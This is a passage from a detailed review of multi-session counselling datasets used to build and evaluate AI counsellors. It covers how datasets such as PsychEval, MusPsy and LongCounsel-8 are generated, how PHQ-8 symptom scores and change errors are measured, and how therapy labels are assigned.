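The plan has two rules: no session may draw on events that have not happened yet, and the model may infer details that the report omits. The dataset depends on the second rule because a journal article can't contain seven or eight sessions of talk, but the rule also means that most of what the client and counsellor say has no source in the report.

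The model then works through the sessions in order:

1. **Preparation.** It selects counsellor skills that suit the stage and the session's goals. The counsellor's side gets the last summary and only those parts of the profile that the client has already disclosed. The student's counsellor doesn't know about the beating until she mentions it.
2. **Dialogue.** It writes the session, with a reasoning trace before each counsellor utterance.
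3. **Summary.** It condenses the session and adds any new disclosures to the counsellor's copy of the profile.
4. **Revised plan.** It compares the client's progress with the plan, decides whether to move on or go over the same ground again, and sets the goals for the next session.

The fourth step matters most for realism because it lets a bad session change the next one. Pan and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The overall plan exists before the first session, so the sessions may have had little room to depart from it. Psychology researchers checked randomly chosen dialogues, and faulty passages were sent back to be rewritten or corrected by hand.

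The finished dataset has 2,798 sessions. Each case has six to ten sessions, with an average of 7.6. On average, assessment takes 1.8 sessions, intervention 4.1 and the ending 1.6. A session has about 24 turns. About two-thirds of the cases concern relationships with other people or managing emotions, and another sixth concern academic stress.

These figures come from the version the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published in July 2026. The dataset is the same size as in the January preprint. The ACL version adds two human raters' review of 231 sessions. Its abstract no longer mentions the promised environment in which AI counsellors could train themselves, but the body of the paper still does.

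The limitations section changed more. Pan and colleagues acknowledge in both versions that the reports include few acutely suicidal or highly resistant clients. In the preprint, they put this among the "natural constraints of the current research landscape rather than shortcomings of the framework". The ACL version simply lists it as a limitation, which is fairer to anyone planning to use the data.

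The preprint's ethics statement is missing from the ACL version. It said that the original reports had passed ethical review with informed consent, and that PsychEval was for academic research only, under a usage agreement. Anyone using the files may need to check the public repository for those terms. The original consent may also not cover this use, since a client who agreed to a journal article did not necessarily agree to have a language model write eight sessions based on their case.

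### MusPsy and DiaCBT

MusPsy also starts from case reports published in journals and professional books. It is larger than PsychEval, with 1,400 clients who average 6.17 sessions each, and another 100 client profiles for testing. All the counselling is CBT. GPT-4o extracts the facts about a client that stay the same, the client's changing state, and a goal for each session.

Wang and colleagues found that a model repeats itself and loses coherence when it writes sessions one at a time, but writes shallow sessions when it produces them all at once. They therefore have the model first write a short version of every session in a single pass, with three or four turns each. The model then expands each short version into a full session, using the earlier short versions as context.

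This keeps the sessions consistent but fixes their course in advance. The short version of the sixth session exists before the model has written the first in full, so nothing the client says in the full first session can change the sixth. PsychEval's session-by-session method is better in this respect, at least in principle.

In MusPsy, the client profile, the counsellor's notes (observations, goals and homework) and a running summary carry over from one session to the next. Wang and colleagues modelled these on the records that CBT practitioners keep. They argue that an AI counsellor needs them because full transcripts can easily exceed what a model can read at once. That concern is reasonable for real counselling but hardly applies to MusPsy, where an entire case averages fewer than 5,000 words and any current model could read all of it. A good score on MusPsy is therefore weak evidence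 that a system can choose what to remember from forty hours of conversation.

Wang and colleagues give a public download address for MusPsy, but Pan and colleagues list the dataset as not open in their comparison table, probably because they relied on MusPsy's 2025 preprint.

*DiaCBT* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 108 generated cases of exactly five sessions each, none based on a real course of counselling. The researchers collected 53 transcripts of CBT sessions from the American Psychological Association's website and a textbook, and had psychology graduates label what the therapist was doing in each passage. The clients came from two crowdsourced collections of negative thoughts. A language model expanded each thought into a cognitive conceptualisation diagram, a chart used in CBT to connect a person's core beliefs with a situation, the thoughts it triggers, and the resulting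 emotions and behaviour. The model then wrote the sessions, using passages from the transcripts as examples. Reviewers kept 2,613 of the 3,600 passages.

DiaCBT's labels include "weekly review" and "homework assignments", so a researcher can easily find where a counsellor picks up last week's work. But the dataset has only 249 passages of weekly review, although 432 of its sessions follow an earlier one. It has 18 passages on preventing relapse, so at least 90 of the 108 cases contain none. Some preparation for relapse may be under another label, since each passage has only one, but DiaCBT clearly has too few examples for learning how to end a course of CBT.

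Zhou and colleagues describe the length of their dialogues as consistent with the collected transcripts. The lengths are similar only if a whole generated case, at 265 utterances, is compared with a single collected session, at 280. One generated session has 53 utterances. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that the dialogues are much shorter than actual sessions. They also call for future work on multi-session interactions, even though their own dataset is multi-session.

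Zhou and colleagues trained an AI counsellor on DiaCBT and tested it in single conversations with simulated clients, averaging 12 turns. It did better than the systems it was compared with on most measures, including the number of probing questions it asked. But no client returned for a second session, so the test can't show whether linking the five sessions helped. The main text gives no download address for the dataset, so other researchers may not be able to test this either.

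### One conversation in several pieces

Two other datasets use the terms of multi-session counselling but don't contain sessions in the ordinary sense. One is TheraPhase, which anyone can download. Na, Shen and colleagues (2024) created it for *Multi-Session Client-Centered Treatment Outcome Evaluation in Psychotherapy* to measure whether clients improve over treatment, because popular transcript collections such as AnnoMI had no later sessions. For each of 400 clients in CPsyCoun's reconstructed dialogues, GPT-4 extracted the information belonging to the start of treatment. TheraPhase pairs this extract with the complete record.

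The "after" text therefore contains the "before" text, and this causes trouble when it comes to scoring. A language model rates the client on several groups of symptoms, giving 0 for no symptoms, 1 for minimal ones and 2 for clear ones, with a separate code for anything the client hasn't mentioned. The client's distress score is the average of the ratings above zero:

distress = sum of ratings above zero ÷ number of ratings above zero

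The treatment outcome is the second distress score minus the first, so a negative number means improvement. Suppose a client first describes clear depression, rated 2, and later mentions mild anxiety, rated 1. The average falls from 2 to 1.5. This would count as improvement in TheraPhase, although the depression is no better and the client has revealed another symptom. The same could happen with two real sessions, but the risk is greater here because the second text always includes the first and usually adds to it.

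Na and colleagues acknowledge that splitting single conversations "cannot fully capture the characteristics of true multi-session data". TheraPhase is a reasonable test of whether a model notices changes in what a client reports, but it can't test anything that depends on the client going away and coming back.

*Psy-Insight* is a harder case because language models did not write most of its dialogue. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) gathered counselling dialogues from books, blogs and large collections of scraped text, and used language models to tidy the format and match the dialogue with the explanations printed around it. The dataset has 189 cases, 114 in English and 75 in Chinese, with 951 "sessions".

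A session in Psy-Insight is a stretch of talk on one topic. It averages about 12 utterances in English and 13 in Chinese, and a whole English case averages 54. These lengths are roughly what one would expect from a textbook, where an author prints the exchanges that illustrate a point and summarises the rest. Some cases may well include excerpts from different weeks, but the session boundaries don't show where one week ends. Pan and colleagues nevertheless list Psy-Insight as a multi-session dataset, which is consistent with the Psy-Insight paper's own terminology.

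Psy-Insight is open for academic research, and users must agree not to trace the people in it. Chen, Sun and colleagues replaced real names with stock ones and recorded the source of each text. Recording a source does not give permission to republish the text, however, so a cautious developer would want to know which of the books are still in copyright.

### Human records of whole courses

The largest set of recordings of long treatments that researchers can readily obtain is in the Alexander Street collection. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) uses only the collection's one-to-one counselling, which comes to 1,610 sessions from 37 clients. That is an average of about 44 sessions per client, nearly six times PsychEval's figure. The sessions average 151 utterances, almost three times the length of an entire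 English case in Psy-Insight.

Linked sessions also let Chen, Swartz and colleagues test whether clients open up more when rapport was strong in the previous session, which would be impossible with a collection of single sessions. They had to leave out each client's first session because it had no previous session. They were surprised to find no association. Clients did disclose slightly more when the therapist's last utterance had been empathic or exploratory. This is thin evidence that rapport doesn't matter, because the study had only 37 clients and a language model estimated rapport from transcripts.

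The therapists in the Alexander Street sample are unknown, and Chen, Swartz and colleagues can say only that each client probably saw the same therapist throughout. They found no reliable information on the kind of therapy. Clients who attend 44 sessions are also unusual, since people who complete a course of treatment with the NHS average about eight. The researchers used the transcripts under a licence that allows authorised users to work with them for research, education and other non-commercial purposes. Under those terms, a university can test an AI counsellor against the transcripts, but a company could not use them to build a product.

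The second record comes from a clinical trial at several centres, in which people who hear distressing voices talked to a digital version of the voice. *AVATAR Therapy Dialogue Corpus* (Edwards, Ward and colleagues, 2025) describes a million words of transcribed sessions from the trial. The avatar starts out hostile and gradually yields over the course of treatment, while a therapist takes part as a third speaker. The transcripts also mark non-speech sounds that might matter clinically. The corpus is valuable as a record of change over time, and it covers people with more severe difficulties than most open datasets do. It would be a poor model for ordinary counselling, which has two speakers, neither of them meant to be hostile. Its public catalogue entry shows no files to download and no licence.

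The closest human equivalent to PsychEval is much smaller and entirely private. *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (Ong, Arnaout and colleagues, 2025) uses 77 one-hour sessions that two therapists conducted in 2023 with six clients, five with generalised anxiety disorder and one with major depression. Each client had between 6 and 16 sessions, with an average of 12.8.

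Researchers replaced identifying details with placeholders such as "[HUSBAND]", but Ong and colleagues still treated the transcripts as confidential. They processed the transcripts with a model that could run locally and gave outside models only the resulting general themes. They have published their instructions to the models, annotation examples and results, but not the sessions.

| Dataset | Source of the dialogue | Cases | Sessions per case | What a later session can draw on | Access |
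|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsychEval | Language model, from case reports | 369 | 7.6 | Summary, disclosed profile, revised plan | Public |
| MusPsy | Language model, from case reports | 1,400 | 6.2 | Profile, notes, summary | Public |
| DiaCBT | Language model, with transcripts as examples | 108 | 5 | Diagram of the client's beliefs | No address in main text |
| TheraPhase | GPT-4 extracts from reconstructed dialogue | 400 | One record in two versions | The whole first version | Public |
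| Psy-Insight | Books, blogs and scraped text | 189 | 5.0 stretches on one topic | Background text, where the source has any | Public, research only |
| Alexander Street sample | Clients and therapists | 37 | 43.5 | All earlier sessions | Licensed, non-commercial |
| AVATAR corpus | Trial participants, avatars and therapists | – | – | Earlier sessions | No files listed |
| Ong and colleagues' sessions | Clients and therapists | 6 | 12.8 | All earlier sessions | Private |

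### The trouble with published case reports

The public datasets in the table are less independent of one another than they appear. PsychEval and MusPsy both come from case reports, and TheraPhase comes from CPsyCoun, which was based on counselling reports. The client profiles in LongCounsel-8 come from the cases behind PsychEval. If published reports give a distorted picture of counselling, nearly all the open multi-session data will share the distortion.

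Published case reports probably favour successful treatments, because counsellors choose which clients to write up, and a treatment that worked and illustrates a method makes a better article than one that ended without a clear result. Pan and colleagues say that their reports contain few high-risk or resistant clients, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they paid too little attention to resistant clients in both their data and their tests. Neither paper reports how many of its source cases ended badly. The researchers could presumably get that number by going back to the reports, and it would help a great deal in judging how skewed the cases are.

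The reconstruction also makes the cases more uniform. Every PsychEval case passes through the same three stages and has at least one closing session. No client leaves before the sixth session, though many real clients do. Pan and colleagues treat steady improvement as a sign of quality. They compare the client's scores from one session to the next and find a "healing" trajectory in PsychEval, while some of the scores in Psy-Insight get worse. They conclude that only PsychEval authentically models how clients change. But real clients sometimes get worse for a week or a month, so a dataset in which they rarely do is less realistic. Psy-Insight's scores are also a poor guide to how clients change, because they compare topics rather than weeks.

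Researchers usually defend using case reports by saying that nothing else is available. Wang and colleagues say that authentic counselling data is nearly impossible to obtain and share ethically, and call their use of case reports "a necessary compromise". They are mostly right. The human records described above are licensed, private or missing their files, and a case report at least follows one real person from the first meeting to the last. It also shows what the counsellor decided to do next, which a generator could not get from a list of symptoms.

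Still, "the only shareable record" is a slight overstatement. University researchers could use the Alexander Street transcripts to check how often real clients forget their homework, change the subject or come back worse, then compare those rates with PsychEval's without releasing the transcripts. A case report doesn't give a tester the full record they need either, because it summarises the whole course and quotes only a few minutes of it. An AI counsellor that does well on PsychEval has usefully shown that it can follow a plan over several sessions and remember what the client said, but not that it can keep a client who is thinking of giving up.

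Some of the tidiness is also easy to fix. A developer using the same method could end a third of the cases early, or have a client come back with the homework undone and a complaint about last week. Such cases would follow the published reports less closely but would probably be more like an ordinary counsellor's caseload.

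## A symptom score for every session

Even a dataset that included missed homework and early exits would not show whether each client got better, and a transcript can mislead, as Dana's fourth session did. To tell whether a client improved, a researcher needs a session outcome label, a standardised symptom score attached to a single session.

Without symptom scores, linked sessions show only what the client said each week. Clients can sound better than they are because they want to please the counsellor or have moved on to an easier topic. Anyone who infers improvement from the transcripts has to assume that it can be detected there, which is often what is being tested.

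Some researchers fill the gap with a language model's estimates, as Wang and colleagues did for their simulated clients' moods. *Psy-Chronicle* (2026) simulates 50 students who each attend ten weekly sessions, with changes in their lives between sessions, and measures, among other things, how far their negative feelings fall within a session. Such estimates can help to compare AI counsellors, but they depend on how the model predicts a client will respond. If the model tends to predict that warm, competent-sounding sessions help, its estimates will probably show that they did.

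England's national talking therapy service measures depression at every session, as Li and colleagues point out, but researchers rarely get the scores and the dialogue together. *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* describes a service that collected scores at every session but could supply only each patient's first and last. *Language Markers of Emotion Flexibility Predict Depression and Anxiety Treatment Outcomes* (2026) comes closer, pairing real message-based therapy with symptom scores at the start and about every three weeks until week 12. In Li and colleagues' survey of counselling dialogue, only their own LongCounsel-8 and its forerunner, CounselArc, have a depression score for each of several sessions, and language models wrote the dialogue in both.

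### What the PHQ-8 measures

Both datasets use the PHQ-8, which measures how often eight symptoms have bothered a person over the past two weeks: little interest or pleasure, low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, changes in appetite, feeling bad about oneself, trouble concentrating, and slowed or restless movement. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 24. *PHQ-8 Days* gives the usual bands: 0 to 4 means no significant symptoms, 5 to 9 mild, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe, and 20 or more severe.

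*Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany's adult population 2008–2023* reports pooled data in which the screening cutoff of 10 correctly identifies 86 per cent of people with major depression and 86 per cent of those without it. A change in score that matters very little to the patient can still cross a cutoff and make a large difference to a service's statistics. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service* includes a definition of success, with a slightly lower cutoff on the nine-item PHQ-9, under which a fall from 9 to 8 is enough.

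Li and colleagues therefore also look at the size of a change, and count five points as clinically meaningful. The NHS requires a six-point change on the PHQ-9 before it treats the change as larger than the questionnaire's measurement error, according to *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services*. For *How much change is enough?*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) interviewed 400 UK primary care patients four times, two weeks apart. They found that a fall of about 1.7 points on the PHQ-9 was enough to make patients more likely to report feeling better than feeling the same. Five points is a reasonable compromise for a benchmark, but a method that misses a three-point improvement may miss a change the client cares about.

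The questionnaire's two-week window is awkward for weekly counselling because consecutive questionnaires would overlap by a week. A session's score reflects the two weeks before it more than the session itself.

### One interview per person

DAIC-WOZ is the main source of real transcripts with PHQ-8 scores. It belongs to a collection introduced in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (2014). Each of the 189 DAIC-WOZ participants has one PHQ-8 score and talked once to Ellie, an animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room. Researchers can use the dataset to test whether a method can detect depression from one conversation, but not whether it can detect that person's recovery.

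A method can also score well on DAIC-WOZ without learning anything from what depressed people say. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, trained models to detect depression from Ellie's side of the interview alone. On the development interviews, one such model scored 0.88 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, while the same type of model scored 0.85 when it read only the participants' words. The model that read Ellie's side relied on a few prompts, such as the question of whether the participant still goes to therapy. The results were less consistent on the test interviews, where a second type of model did much better with the participants' words than with Ellie's.

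### How LongCounsel-8 gets its scores

*EmoTrack* (Wu, Li and He, 2026) introduced CounselArc in May, and the same researchers expanded it into LongCounsel-8 in September. In both datasets, they set each session's score before a language model writes any dialogue.

PsychEval takes its client profiles from case reports, but its symptom scores come from other people, the participants in a dataset called PSYCHE-D. *Predicting Changes in Depression Severity Using the PSYCHE-D (Prediction of Severity Change-Depression)*, by Makhmutova, Kainkaryam and colleagues (2022), describes the dataset. The participants were Americans in a year-long study called Digital Signals in Chronic Pain, who wore Fitbits and filled in the PHQ-9 every three months. Wu and colleagues put each person's five PHQ-9 totals in order and attached the sequence to a client profile.

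The software then matches each total to a set of symptoms. If the second total in a sequence is 12, for example, it picks a respondent to a US national health survey whose nine answers also add up to 12, perhaps with 3 for sleep and 3 for tiredness. It drops the answer about self-harm and uses the other eight as the client's symptoms for that session.

The model playing the client receives five short descriptions of behaviour for each symptom instead of these numbers. The descriptions avoid the questionnaire's wording. One for severe sleep trouble might be that the client gives up on sleep at four most mornings and folds laundry until the others wake. The model hints at these troubles in ordinary speech. The model playing the counsellor receives only the conversation, notes from earlier sessions and guidance on what to do next.

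After the session, the simulated client fills in the PHQ-8 five times, with the questions in a different order each time, and the software averages the answers. Each session therefore has two labels, the averaged self-report and the preset score. The researchers train methods for estimating depression on the self-report and test them against the preset score.

CounselArc has 3,690 cases, all written by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. LongCounsel-8 adds 3,690 cases by GPT-5.6 Luna and 369 by GPT-5.4-mini, bringing the total to 7,749. Each session has 20 counsellor utterances and 20 client utterances. The licence rules out commercial use, and Wu and colleagues say that users must request access and wait for approval.

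Fixing the score first gives the researchers a known answer to test against, which no real clinic could provide. It also means that nothing the counsellor says can affect the score. If Dana were a LongCounsel-8 client, her fall from 15 to 6 would have been set before her counsellor asked about the two emails, and it would have been the same if the counsellor had been rude. The dataset can therefore be used to test software that estimates depression from a transcript, but not to find out which kind of counselling helps. A developer who trained an AI counsellor to imitate the sessions in which clients improved would be copying counselling that hadn't caused the improvement.

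### Session error and change error

Li and colleagues measure two kinds of error:

session error = | predicted score − true score |

change error = | predicted change − true change |

They average the first over all sessions and the second over all pairs of consecutive sessions. Suppose a client's true scores are 12 and then 9, and two methods estimate them from the transcripts.

| | First session | Second session | Change | Average session error | Change error |
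|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 12 | 9 | −3 | – | – |
| Method A | 9 | 6 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Method B | 11 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

Method A's two scores are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, so its estimate of the change is exactly right. Method B is closer on each session but misses the improvement completely. A benchmark that reported only session error would rank B first, although A would be more useful to a clinician who wanted to know whether treatment was working.

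Neither method detects that the client crossed the cutoff of 10. Method A places the client below the cutoff from the start, and Method B places the client above it throughout. A small error in the estimated change isn't enough to detect a crossing, because both scores must also be on the correct side of the cutoff.

### Why the methods miss change

Li and colleagues tested five existing methods, in nine versions, on the Qwen cases. All of them learned something from the dialogue. The best had a session error of 2.59, compared with 3.90 for always guessing the same typical score.

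None of the methods beat a baseline that predicts no change for any client. The baseline had a change error of 2.478, and the best method on this measure, a version of LMIQ, had 2.708. LMIQ has a language model fill in questionnaires from the transcript and estimates the PHQ-8 score from the answers.

This result is less bad than it sounds, because scores change little between sessions. In about half of the cases, all five scores span less than five points, and neighbouring sessions differ by only 2.48 points on average. Predicting no change is therefore usually close, but it is useless to a clinician because it never detects an improvement or a relapse. When a score changed by five points or more, the versions that read only the current session got the direction right 72 to 83 per cent of the time.

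The methods detected some real change but exaggerated it. Without earlier sessions, LMIQ's estimated changes correlated at 0.39 with the true changes. By a rough calculation, multiplying every estimated change by a little over a third would have brought LMIQ's squared error about 15 per cent below that of the no-change baseline. Change error alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a method tracks changes in a client's symptoms, because a method can lower it just by predicting smaller changes.

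Session error has a different weakness, because a method can do well on it by working out roughly how depressed each client is in general. Consistent differences between clients account for 77 per cent of the variation in the scores. Li and colleagues calculated that repeating a client's true average at every session, which detects no change at all, would give a session error of 1.70, lower than any method they tested.

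The methods also missed most crossings of the cutoff. On the Qwen cases, none detected more than 30 per cent of upward crossings or 33 per cent of downward ones, and the best figure on the Luna cases was 40 per cent. Two-thirds of the sessions at a crossing had scores within three points of the cutoff, which is about the typical error for a session. Detecting a crossing requires placing two sessions on the correct side of the cutoff, and the methods placed each session correctly only 53 to 64 per cent of the time. Some of these misses matter little, since a client whose score goes from 10 to 9 has hardly changed.

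Counsellors read their notes before they see a client, so a method might also do better if it can read earlier sessions. Li and colleagues tested this by joining all the earlier transcripts to the current one for LMIQ and AIDA. AIDA has a language model rate 23 features of the transcript and calculates a score from the ratings. Change error fell from 3.08 to 2.71 for LMIQ and from 3.22 to 2.83 for AIDA.

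Most of this gain came from smaller estimates of change. When clients improved by about seven points, LMIQ estimated an average fall of 3.4 points using only the current session, but 1.2 with the earlier sessions included. AIDA's estimate went from 2.3 points to 0.4, so it missed nearly all of the improvement. Estimates of worsening shrank much less, from 3.1 to 1.7 for LMIQ and from 2.0 to 1.5 for AIDA. The estimates also correlated less with the true changes, so they had not simply been scaled down.

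Li and colleagues suggest that symptoms from earlier sessions keep the estimate high after the client has improved. By Dana's eighth session, the joined transcript would still include her descriptions of lying awake and reading every email ten times. A client who gets worse adds new complaints to the text, but the software still counts the old ones even if a recovering client stops mentioning them. TheraPhase's outcome scores have a similar problem.

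A more selective memory reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Wu and colleagues' method, also called EmoTrack, condenses the previous session and learns how much weight to give it. On CounselArc, this memory cut session error by 9.2 per cent when a client's score had stayed the same, but raised it by 2.2 per cent after a change of five points or more. A clinician would probably want to hear first about the clients whose condition has just changed.

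### How far to trust the scores

A LongCounsel-8 client is a composite of several people. The life story comes from a Chinese case report, the course of depression from an American with a Fitbit, and the symptoms from survey respondents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked whether the parts fit together. The life story seems to have little to do with the score. In their baselines, predicting a client's score from other cases with the same profile gave a session error of 4.31, worse than the 3.90 from ignoring the profile. A method therefore can't lower its error by recognising the client, but a real person's history would presumably help predict how depressed they are.

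The timing is also artificial. The five scores were originally three months apart, but the instructions for writing the dialogue give only the order of the sessions, so a year may read like five consecutive weeks of counselling. The software also chooses a survey respondent separately for each session, so a client whose total stays at 8 could have trouble sleeping in one session and feel worthless in the next. Real symptoms probably persist more than this. The methods did badly at identifying which symptoms had changed, but this is weak evidence of how they would do with real clients.

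Many of these clients also have little room to improve. In PSYCHE-D, about 43 per cent of scores were in the band for no depressive symptoms, according to *Using digital phenotyping to capture depression symptom variability*. A client who starts at 4 can't improve by five points, however good the counselling is.

Li and colleagues support their labels by showing that the simulated clients' self-reports closely match the preset scores. They differ by only 0.29 to 0.54 points on average, and the correlation is at least 0.99. But the same simulated client produces both the dialogue and the self-report, using the same private cues. Wu and colleagues had also tested the cues beforehand and kept those that led the simulator to report the intended scores. The close match shows that the procedure works as designed, but Li and colleagues accept that it doesn't show that a real person with a score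 of 12 would talk like a simulated client with the same score.

Even this agreement is weaker for the most depressed clients. Among Qwen sessions with a preset score of 15 or more, the self-report was always too high, by an average of 3.4 points. These sessions make up only 7.6 per cent of the set, so they hardly affect the overall average. A method trained on the self-reports may learn to overestimate severe depression, which is safer than underestimating it but would still mislead anyone tracking a client's recovery.

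The clearest reason for caution is that two methods rank in opposite order on CounselArc and DAIC-WOZ. A text model trained directly on transcripts had the lowest session error on CounselArc, at 2.59 against AIDA's 3.22. On the real interviews in DAIC-WOZ, its error was 4.09 and AIDA's was 2.82. The amount of training data may explain much of the reversal, since the text model was trained on 2,583 generated cases but only 107 real interviews. Wu and colleagues say that validating this work still requires real multi-session counselling with PHQ scores. Until somebody can share such data, a developer who uses the LongCounsel-8 ranking to choose a method for real clients could easily choose the wrong one.

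## Labels for the kind of therapy

A therapy label names the kind of counselling a client was having, such as CBT or psychodynamic therapy. Researchers need to know this as well as whether the client got better, which a symptom score can show. They attach these labels to datasets, cases, sessions or single techniques.

### Four meanings of a therapy label

The broadest label covers a whole dataset. Li and colleagues describe CACTUS as a CBT dataset, so every dialogue in it counts as CBT whatever the counsellor does. PsychEval labels each case according to the published report it is based on. Its integrative cases, in which the counsellor combines several therapies, also have session labels, because the plan for each session lists the therapies to use. The narrowest label applies to a single technique, such as cognitive restructuring, in which the counsellor helps a client examine and revise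 a distorted thought.

These labels can differ without anyone making a mistake. If Dana's father had died before her fifth session, her counsellor might have spent the whole hour listening, and the case would still be CBT.

The same words can serve several therapies, so technique labels are less precise than they look. In her last session, Dana says that she nearly rang the counsellor after reading her sister's job application, and the counsellor replies, "Nearly. What did you do instead?" The question is CBT if the plan is for Dana to name a way of coping that she will need later. A behavioural counsellor could ask it to check that she went without the reassurance that keeps her fear going. A solution-focused counsellor could ask it because the episode is an exception to the problem. The reply alone is not enough to choose between these labels, although the plan or the counsellor's next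 few questions might be.

In *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), five psychologists used ten categories to label what the counsellor was doing in transcripts of real and generated sessions. The real sessions came from CBT and closely related therapies, but about 82 per cent of the labels went to asking for information or to reflecting and summarising, which counsellors of every kind do.

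The psychologists also agreed less on the more distinctive techniques. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.71 for asking questions, 0.45 for offering an interpretation and 0.34 for challenging a belief. Rare labels tend to score lower on this scale, so the gap may overstate how hard the distinctive techniques are to identify. Still, a therapy label on a single utterance will usually be a guess, and a whole session provides much more evidence.

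### Which therapies have data

CBT accounts for roughly four-fifths of the sessions in the table of open datasets below, and CACTUS alone for about three-fifths. CBT is probably the easiest therapy for a language model to write because it has a recognisable agenda and well-documented techniques.

The CBT label also covers a wide range of therapy. Pan and colleagues count dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for managing intense emotions, as a kind of CBT, but the inventory on which Baldo and colleagues based their categories lists it separately. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), which assesses real therapists' sessions, uses a special scale to rate therapy for psychosis because the general CBT scale doesn't cover the skills it requires.

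Motivational interviewing has datasets in several languages. AnnoMI contains 133 English conversations from teaching videos. For *KMI*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 Korean dialogues from posts on a counselling website. They trained a small model on AnnoMI to predict what a counsellor would do next, such as reflect or ask an open question, and GPT-4 then wrote the matching utterance. The Korean counsellor's choices therefore follow patterns learned from English-language videos. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a possible cultural bias but expect the core principles to hold across cultures.

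Gunal, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected 74 Spanish-language videos from YouTube for *Examining Spanish Counseling with MIDAS*. Some show professional counsellors giving demonstrations, and others show psychology students in role-play.

HamRaz is a dataset of generated person-centred therapy dialogues in Persian. GPT-4o classified 4,000 questions from Iranian psychology websites by whether person-centred therapy would suit them. Each of the 3,400 dialogues in the finished dataset therefore got its therapy label before the counsellor had said anything.

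*Thousand Voices of Trauma* (Suhas, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 generated sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The client recounts the traumatic memory in detail (imaginal exposure) and then discusses the experience with the therapist. Each session has six parts, each counted as a "conversation", for a total of 3,000. Under Pan and colleagues' definitions, prolonged exposure would be a behavioural therapy.

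Only two datasets in the table cover a range of therapies. Pan and colleagues count seven therapies in CPsyCoun, whose dialogues are all single sessions. PsychEval has 148 cases of CBT, 50 each of psychodynamic, humanistic-existential and postmodernist therapy, 43 of behavioural therapy and 28 of integrative therapy.

| Therapy label | Dataset | Size | Source of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT | CACTUS | 31,577 sessions | Language model |
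| CBT | MusPsy | 1,400 cases, about 8,600 sessions | Language model, from case reports |
| CBT | DiaCBT | 108 cases, 540 sessions | Language model, with transcripts as examples |
| Motivational interviewing | AnnoMI | 133 sessions | Demonstration videos |
| Motivational interviewing | KMI | 1,000 sessions | Language model |
| Motivational interviewing | MIDAS | 74 sessions | Demonstration and role-play videos |
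| Person-centred | HamRaz | 3,400 sessions | Language model |
| Prolonged exposure | Thousand Voices of Trauma | 500 sessions | Language model |
| Seven therapies | CPsyCoun | 3,084 sessions | Language model, from counselling reports |
| Five therapies and integrative | PsychEval | 369 cases, 2,798 sessions | Language model, from case reports |

A developer building a psychodynamic counsellor would have PsychEval's 50 cases and whatever CPsyCoun can add. Real sessions don't fill the gap, because even the large Alexander Street sample described earlier lacks reliable information on the kind of therapy.

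### Integrative therapy and when to switch

Many clients don't fit into one therapy, and integrative counsellors draw on several. Pan and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. In technical eclecticism, the counsellor picks whichever technique suits the problem without adopting the theory it came from. In theoretical integration, the counsellor combines the theories into one explanation of the client's difficulties.

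Suppose Dana had kept doing her email experiments but put every good result down to luck. Her counsellor might have decided that her fear had less to do with emails than with a parent who punished mistakes, and spent several sessions on that instead. The counsellor would first have had to notice that CBT had stalled. Chen, Liu and colleagues cite clinical work on "therapeutic flexibility", which means adjusting the treatment to the client's progress, and conclude that an AI system that keeps the same approach throughout is not good enough.

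A model can't learn when to switch therapies from cases that each use only one. When a counsellor in a CBT or psychodynamic case meets an obstacle, they continue with the same therapy. A model trained on both kinds of case could learn to follow whichever therapy a developer asks for, but its training data would contain no examples of a counsellor switching between them. It might learn which problems tend to go with which therapy, but that pattern could reflect only what the journals publish, since no client in the data receives two different treatments for the same problem.

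Of the eleven resources in Pan and colleagues' comparison, only PsychEval supports integrative therapy. The plan for each integrative session must include a reason for its combination of therapies. One example in the instructions uses humanistic empathy to make the client feel safe, then uses postmodern questions about exceptions to the problem.

At 7.7 sessions per case, the 28 integrative cases contain only about 190 transitions between sessions, and the kind of therapy presumably changes at only some of them. Because the cases were published, most of these changes probably worked, so they would give a model few examples of switching too early or for a bad reason. The dataset has no separate skill list for the integrative cases, while the CBT cases have 1,368 specific skills.

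The instructions for writing the integrative plans are inconsistent about the kind of therapy. They label the middle stage of every plan "core cognitive and behavioural intervention", but require the language model to cover psychodynamic topics in it. One of these is transference, in which a client redirects feelings about an important person towards the counsellor. A plan that follows the instructions exactly can therefore have a CBT heading above a psychodynamic session.

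### The cost of small groups

Small groups also make for imprecise tests. Suppose an AI counsellor succeeds with half of the clients in a group, however the tester defines success. The usual approximation for the 95 per cent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

When the success rate p is 50 per cent and the number of cases n is 28, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 28), or about 18.5 percentage points. The counsellor's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 68 per cent.

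| Therapy in PsychEval | Cases | Share of cases | Margin at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT | 148 | 40% | ±8.1 points |
| Psychodynamic | 50 | 14% | ±13.9 points |
| Humanistic-existential | 50 | 14% | ±13.9 points |
| Postmodernist | 50 | 14% | ±13.9 points |
| Behavioural | 43 | 12% | ±14.9 points |
| Integrative | 28 | 8% | ±18.5 points |

Comparisons between therapies are even less certain. If the AI counsellor succeeded with 60 per cent of the CBT clients and 45 per cent of the integrative ones, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 20 points, so it could easily be chance. Reducing the margin for a single therapy to five points would take about 384 cases, more than PsychEval has altogether.

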